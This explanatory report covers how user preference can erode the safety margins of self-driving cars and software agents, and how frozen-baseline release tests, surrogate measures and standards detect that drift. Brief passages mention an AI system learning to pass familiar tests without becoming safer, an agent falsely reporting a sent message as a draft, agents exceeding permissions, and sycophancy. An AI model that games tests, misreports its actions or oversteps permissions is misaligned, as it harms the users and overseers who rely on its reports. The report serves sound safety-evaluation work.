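*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) turns the rule "do not hit someone from behind" into a minimum following distance. It is part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up during its response time and only then starts to brake:

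minimum gap = v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) - u² / (2 × c)

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u. The rear car's response time is t, its acceleration during that time is a, and its minimum braking afterward is b. The front car's maximum braking is c. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s²:

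minimum gap = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.25 = about 79 meters

The paper proves mathematically that a car will not hit the car in front if it keeps at least this gap and responds as the model requires whenever the gap becomes too short. The company therefore doesn't have to wait for crashes to find out whether the rule works. But the proof holds only if the assumed numbers hold in practice, and the required gap depends heavily on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake.

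| Assumed braking of the rear car | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 151 m | 5.0 |
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 |

User preference can still shorten the gap through the assumed braking rate. If customers complained that other drivers kept cutting in, a manufacturer could raise that rate from 4 to 6 m/s² and halve the gap. The car would still obey the formula, and the proof would still be valid. Assuming 8 m/s² would cut the gap to 19 meters, about the 0.6 seconds that drivers in the California test chose most often. If worn tires then limited the car's braking to 5 m/s², it would need 55 meters.

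Passengers' preference for gentle braking would instead require a longer gap. A car that never braked harder than the 2.5 m/s² they found comfortable would need to stay 151 meters back. But a company would probably program its cars to brake gently on ordinary trips and hard only in emergencies, which would satisfy passengers without lengthening the gap.

The paper acknowledges that these numbers trade safety against usefulness. If the car had to allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly, it would have to stay so far back that traffic could not flow normally. The paper therefore argues that regulators should set the numbers. That would take the choice away from engineers facing user complaints, although drivers and manufacturers can lobby regulators too.

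### Correcting a model from outside

Designers can also place a limit outside the model that learns from preferences. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) freeze a driving model and add a second model that can correct it. The second model intervenes only when the original would eventually cause a collision but the car can still get back to a state that the original handles safely.

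In simulations of 1,708 urban scenarios, this method reduced safety incidents by 48 percent while largely preserving the model's driving performance. Its guarantee excludes situations from which the car can't recover, and it depends on neural networks correctly judging which situations those are. The guarantee is also specific to one driving model, so if the company later tuned that model to drive more briskly, the set of situations it could handle safely would change, and the company would have to work out again when to intervene.

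Developers can do something similar with language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost while the model writes each response, without changing the model itself.

### Speed limiters

Limits on what users may set can work however a system learns, but only if users tolerate them. For example, intelligent speed assistance informs drivers of the speed limit or keeps the car from exceeding it. The EU has required some form of it in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off until they next start the car.

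*Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Comte, 2001) compared a speed limiter that drivers could switch off with a mandatory one. Sixteen volunteers, eight for each version, drove a route through towns and villages once without the limiter and twice with it. Those who could switch it off left it on in congested traffic, where they couldn't speed anyway, but tended to switch it off in villages and on faster urban roads, where it would have helped most. They also used it less on the second drive with it, and the drivers who admitted to speeding used it least.

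Comte concluded from the whole project, which also included simulator studies, that a voluntary limiter was about half as effective as a mandatory one. Based on changes in a few drivers' speeds, the predicted reduction in accidents on one busy urban road was 15 percent with the mandatory version and 2 percent with the voluntary one.

Drivers couldn't disable the mandatory limiter, but in the simulator they seemed to adapt to it. In one study, they pulled out at junctions into gaps of 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds without the limiter. In urban areas, the share of car-following time they spent less than a second behind the car ahead rose from 4.6 to 7.4 percent. Their trips took no longer, but they reported more frustration and time pressure, so Comte suggests that they were trying to make up for lost time.

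This looks like behavioral adaptation, but it may not have cancelled much of the benefit. The junction gaps were still far longer than the 1.5 seconds that Comte cites as the acceptable minimum. On real roads, observers saw close following less often with the mandatory limiter. But other vehicles overtook the test car about twice as often, and some drivers felt vulnerable because nobody around them had a limiter. That problem would shrink as more cars had one.

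The study is 25 years old, and today's systems may work more smoothly. But the drivers' choices show that a voluntary limit does a poor job of keeping preference from reducing safety, because the people who most want to go faster are the ones who switch it off.

### Rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets limits for driver assistance in Europe and other places that apply it. It requires cars to check that the driver is engaged and to give stronger warnings if the driver doesn't respond. Tesla requested exemptions from these rules.

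Unlike a voluntary speed limiter, the regulation covers what manufacturers may sell, so a driver can't simply opt out from the menu. There is little evidence yet of its effect on crashes. Drivers have found ways around similar checks. Some American owners hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and in 2018 NHTSA told the seller of one such device to stop selling it. A camera is harder to fool, but it can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention.

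Regulators can also loosen a limit at a manufacturer's request, or tighten it, as they did with Tesla's speed offset. Either change leaves a public record, but a change made by preference tuning may not.

### Confirmations and undo buttons

For software agents, the closest equivalent to a mandatory speed limiter is a confirmation prompt that users can't switch off. It would stop users from writing broad approval rules but would not make them read the prompts. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

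A developer could require confirmation only for actions that can't be undone. If these make up 0.8 percent of an agent's actions, as Anthropic estimated, a task with 100 actions would produce about one prompt instead of 100. But fewer prompts may not be enough, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the prompt probably matters too, because Claude Code's users review whole plans more carefully than single commands, and a question like "Send this message to 6,412 people?" is easier to judge than a line of code.

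When actions are reversible, safety depends less on the user's attention at the moment of approval. A file system can keep a copy of everything an agent deletes, and an email service can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it. But somebody still has to notice the mistake. If an agent falsely reports that a message is still a draft, the delay won't help unless the email service itself notifies the user that the message is about to go out.

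Users who find the delay annoying could shorten it, just as drivers turn off a speed limiter. They might also check less carefully because they expect to be able to undo a mistake. No published study appears to have measured this for agents, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. If careful review catches 40 percent of harmful actions and an undo function reverses 80 percent of the rest, review alone leaves 60 percent in place and the two together leave 12 percent. If the undo function led everyone to stop reviewing, 20 percent would remain, which gives up part of the added safety but is still much better than review alone. The undo function would not help, though, with a message that someone has already read.

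## How can tests detect a slow loss of safety?

A limit on risk works only if someone notices when a product gets close to it. Crashes are too rare to show this in time, but tests can show it earlier if they measure safety margins directly and compare every new version with the same baseline.

### Why crash counts are too slow

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(-r × n), which falls to 5 percent when r × n reaches 3. Showing that the rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death.

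Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research institute. To show that it matched the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Real fleets will have some deaths, and estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

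Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, and their successor, Waymo, reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it can cover 300 million miles in less than a year and a half.

That is enough to judge Waymo's overall injury record, but not one software release. A release in use for two weeks would drive about 8 million miles. Even if it had no serious-injury crashes, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 0.375 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.21.

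A developer also has evidence from before the car reaches the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that the realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. Strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence. For a new release, much of that confidence has to come from tests before launch.

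### Measuring margins directly

Surrogate safety measures, such as hard braking, provide data far more often than the crashes they stand in for. Some are available almost continuously. Headway, for example, can be measured whenever one car follows another, so a few hundred trips per version can be enough to detect a small change.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. The simplest form of time to collision suits one car following another. Where paths cross, researchers can use a two-dimensional form of it or post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Post-encroachment time detects close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but only after they have happened.

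Tests that measure only time to collision can miss the kind of drift that preference tuning might cause. Time to collision is undefined while two cars travel at the same speed, so a fleet could halve its following distance and record few additional short times to collision until the cars in front began to brake. A test therefore needs to record headway as well.

Hard braking is easy to count, but it is hard to estimate crashes from that count. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the researchers used natural logarithms, stretches with twice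 as much hard braking had about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1 percent more in California.

The study also compares roads, not versions of a car's software. A badly designed merge makes everyone brake hard and also causes crashes. If one car brakes hard more often than another on the same road, it may be following too closely or may be better at spotting pedestrians.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

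Extreme value theory estimates how often something very rare happens from how often milder versions of it happen. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the earliest concrete model applying it to crashes. Researchers take either the worst event in each block of time or every event beyond some threshold, then fit a curve to those events and extend it to the point of collision.

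With the threshold method, the share of near misses that would be crashes is:

crash share = (1 + ξ × u / σ)^(-1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, such as a time to collision of one second. The scale σ describes how far events typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly events become rarer as they get more extreme. A crash is an event in which the time to collision reaches zero.

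Suppose a fleet has 10,000 near misses a year below one second, with σ = 0.25 and a shape parameter ξ = -0.2. The predicted share of these that are crashes is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, which is about three crashes a year. The prediction rises to 22 if ξ is -0.15 and falls to zero if ξ is -0.25. A small error in estimating ξ can therefore change the predicted number of crashes more than the drift a company is looking for.

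In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked such predictions against police records for five intersections in Leeds. They simulated traffic with a model trained on real driving and fitted the curve to the simulated near misses. All five predictions fell within the 95 percent range for the true crash rate when they fitted each simulation run separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they combined the runs before fitting.

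Those ranges were wide. For an intersection that had averaged one crash a year, anything from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct, so the check could easily miss a doubling of risk. Simulated crashes were far less useful than simulated near misses. At one intersection, they led to an estimate of 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. A company that tests releases in simulation should therefore check that its simulated traffic has realistic near misses and be wary of counting simulated crashes.

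Risk estimates based on real sensor data can also be wrong. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme value model to recordings from Waymo's cars, and the model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. Such errors matter less for comparing two software versions than for estimating absolute risk, provided the errors are similar for both versions.

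Road testing is still necessary alongside these methods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

### When a system learns the test

A surrogate measure of safety can stop working once developers tune a system to it. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes: near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Tuning a system to reduce near-crashes can break both conditions.

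Suppose a car brakes hard 100 times a month, 90 times for false alarms and 10 times for real hazards. Developers penalize hard braking, and the car learns to do it half as often in both situations. The count falls from 100 to 50, which looks like an improvement, but the car now fails to brake hard for five of the 10 real hazards. The one-second braking delay in Uber's car before the Tempe crash could have improved a hard-braking score in the same way.

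Salah and colleagues describe a growing body of work that uses surrogate measures as goals or constraints for controlling vehicles in real time. This can make a car safer, but a measure used to control the car is no longer independent evidence of how safely it drives.

A company can protect its tests by keeping some measures and scenarios away from the people and programs that tune the system. For instance, if the car's training uses hard braking as a measure, the test can use passing distance. The company can also check regularly whether versions that score better on a surrogate measure later have fewer crashes.

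### A release test against a frozen baseline

A frozen baseline is a fixed earlier version or standard against which a company compares every new release. A test that uses one could work as follows:

1. Choose the baseline and the scenarios before seeing the new version's results, and use the same ones for later releases.
2. Write down the largest acceptable loss on each safety measure.
3. Require evidence that the new version's loss is smaller than that.
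4. Report the worst cases as well as the average.
5. Block the release if any measure fails, however much users like the new version.

The third step is a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use it to check that a more convenient drug is not much less effective than an existing one. An ordinary test checks whether two versions differ, so a company can pass by running too few trials to detect a difference. A company that runs too few trials fails a non-inferiority test.

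Consider a robotaxi company that runs the baseline and a new version through 10,000 simulated scenarios each. It allows average headway to fall by at most 0.05 seconds. It also allows the share of scenarios in which time to collision drops below one second to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. For each measure, it calculates:

largest plausible loss = observed loss + 1.645 × standard error

The 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence that the true loss is no larger. If headway varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the results might be:

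| Measure | Baseline | New version | Largest plausible loss | Allowed loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average headway | 2.00 s | 1.97 s | 0.04 s | 0.05 s | Pass |
| Time to collision below 1 s | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.74 points | 0.5 points | Fail |

The new version gets into trouble more often, even though the average looks fine. The observed rise of 0.4 points is within the allowance and just short of statistical significance in an ordinary two-sided test. But the true rise could plausibly be 0.74 points, which is over the allowance, so the company blocks the release even if 55 percent of riders prefer the new version. It can fix the problem or run more scenarios to show that the rise is small enough.

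Comparing each version with the frozen baseline prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, as they would under release-by-release checks in the earlier example of 2 percent steps. If each version followed 0.03 seconds more closely than the last, every one could pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the second would fail against the baseline because it would have lost 0.06 seconds.

A strict test can also block good releases. With 10,000 scenarios, a version exactly as safe as the baseline has about an 80 percent chance of passing the time-to-collision test. If a company tested five independent measures, each with an 80 percent chance of passing, that version would pass all five only about a third of the time. Raising the chance of passing to 99 percent for each measure would take about two and a half times as many scenarios.

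Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A version whose true loss of safety equals the allowed limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. If engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Testing the passing version again on new scenarios would catch most of these lucky passes.

The company will eventually have to replace the baseline, perhaps because the old software can't run with new sensors. It should then record how much safety margin the new baseline has gained or lost relative to the original. Otherwise each replacement could make a small loss part of the standard for later tests.

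### Experiments with real users

Simulated scenarios can't show how people will respond to a change, so a company may also give a new version to some users and compare them with users who don't have it. A decline in the safety measures must be enough to stop the launch, and the test must run long enough to detect one. In the earlier robotaxi example, about 1,560 trips were enough to show which style riders preferred. If near misses happen once in 1,000 trips, detecting a 10 percent rise would take about 3.3 million trips, or nearly seven weeks at 500,000 rides a week. A company that launched after 1,560 trips would know almost nothing about how the change affected safety.

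Tests of driver assistance have to account for when people choose to use it. Suppose half of all miles are easy, with one crash per million miles, and half are hard, with four crashes per million. Drivers use a system for 90 percent of the easy miles and 10 percent of the hard ones. Even if the system has no effect on safety, its crash rate will be 1.3 per million miles and the rate for manual driving will be 3.7, so the system will appear to prevent 65 percent of crashes.

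The same problem can create the appearance of drift or hide real drift. If drivers came to trust the system and used it for half of the hard miles, its crash rate would rise to about 2.1 even if the software stayed the same. A company could avoid this by sending an update to all its cars in random order and comparing cars that have the update with cars that don't yet, counting all miles driven with the system on or off. The result would then include the effect of drivers' choices about when to use the system.

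### People outside the car and outside the company

A safety test that counts only harm to users can miss much of the risk. Airbags deployed in Waymo's own cars 0.05 times per million miles, 95 percent less often than in the human benchmark. The rate was 0.29 when counting every vehicle involved, so in about five out of six of these crashes, airbags deployed only in someone else's vehicle. Crashes of this kind were only about 56 percent less frequent than in the human benchmark, and the figures don't show who caused them.

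Rider ratings also cover only part of the driving. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. When an empty car endangers a cyclist, there is no rider to notice. A release test should therefore set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, so that a gain for riders can't offset a loss to someone else.

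Outsiders can already check some of this, as IIHS did when it compared Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' rate. Waymo also publishes a list that links its crash figures to the reports it files with NHTSA. Crash reports leave out headways and passing distances, so companies could give qualified researchers those measurements for each software release.

Roadside sensors could collect data on near misses without a company's help. Salah and colleagues describe laser scanners that track every road user within about 100 meters. The scanners record anonymous shapes instead of faces and license plates, so researchers would need another way to tell which cars were robotaxis. Tracking errors could also make a safe pass look like a near miss.

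### Equivalent tests for software agents

Developers can compare a software agent with an earlier, unchanged version more easily than they can compare two versions of a car, because they can give both agents the same files and instructions thousands of times. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. None of OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o measured sycophancy, so good results on those tests could not reveal it.

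| Measure | What the test counts |
|---|---|
| Unconfirmed irreversible actions | Payments, messages and permanent deletions that the agent carries out without asking |
| Exceeded permissions | Uses of files, accounts or commands beyond what the user allowed, including attempts that a check blocks |
| Behavior after long use | The same two counts late in a long session, and how often experienced users catch a planted dangerous command |

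Tests can count blocked attempts as near misses. An agent that tries to open forbidden files twice as often as the baseline has become riskier, even if the check stops it every time.

By the rule of three, an agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without an unconfirmed irreversible action probably takes such actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 of them daily. Small tests are also poor at detecting drift. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

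Tests of long-term use need real people, because their attention is part of the safety margin. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is a good template, because testers caught fewer of the commands as a session went on. A developer could repeat it with people who have used the agent for six months, and block a release if they catch fewer commands than users of the baseline do. As with cars, the developer should keep some tasks secret, because an agent may learn to pass familiar tests without becoming safer.

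### What companies and standards already do

Several parts of this approach are already in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and links the result to a claim in the safety case, the company's structured argument that its product is safe. For example, a company might claim that its cars give cyclists enough room, and treat the claim as false if more than 1 pass in 1,000 is closer than a meter.

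*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires indicators that can warn of harm in advance, rather than relying only on harm that has already happened. It also highly recommends checking the indicators' predictions against what happens later. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company might lower its cars' speed, restrict where they drive or ground the fleet.

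A threshold alone can miss slow drift. If 1 pass in 5,000 is too close today, the rate could rise fivefold before the example indicator gave a warning. A claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which would flag cases such as a serious loss that no lower-level indicator had predicted.

Waymo has published the most detailed account of a company's release process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, high-severity risks and behavior around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation and checks whether predicted collision performance has worsened since earlier releases. It also compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. A safety board makes the final decision and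 can release the software in stages.

None of the twelve criteria is a rider rating, but one limits improper stops and delays to other vehicles, so the process also guards against excessive caution. The paper does not publish the targets or describe comparing every release with one frozen version. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a system is ready.

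Tests can reveal a slow loss of safety only by comparing a system with its own earlier performance. Regulators often use a human driver as the baseline instead, which leaves a very safe system a lot of room to get worse. Waymo's injury crash rate, for example, could rise more than fivefold and still be lower than the human rate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds human baselines in both UN and EU rules for automated driving. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, with a safety factor and a separate test for each level of injury.

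Monitoring after release is also incomplete. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing malfunctions, requires companies to monitor their systems in use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that an assessment method should give an early warning when a car stops behaving like the system that passed approval, but does not specify how.

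| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety indicators with thresholds | Required by UL 4600 |
| Checking early indicators against later harm | Highly recommended by UL 4600 |
| Monitoring after release | Required by ISO 21448 |
| Targets set before each evaluation | Documented at Waymo |
| Comparison with earlier releases | Documented at Waymo |
| Separate review of risks to pedestrians and cyclists | Documented at Waymo |
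| Indicators that check other indicators | Proposed by Ratiu and colleagues |
| One frozen baseline, with an automatic block on release | Proposal |
| Updates in random order to measure safety | Proposal |
| The three agent measures as conditions for release | Proposal |
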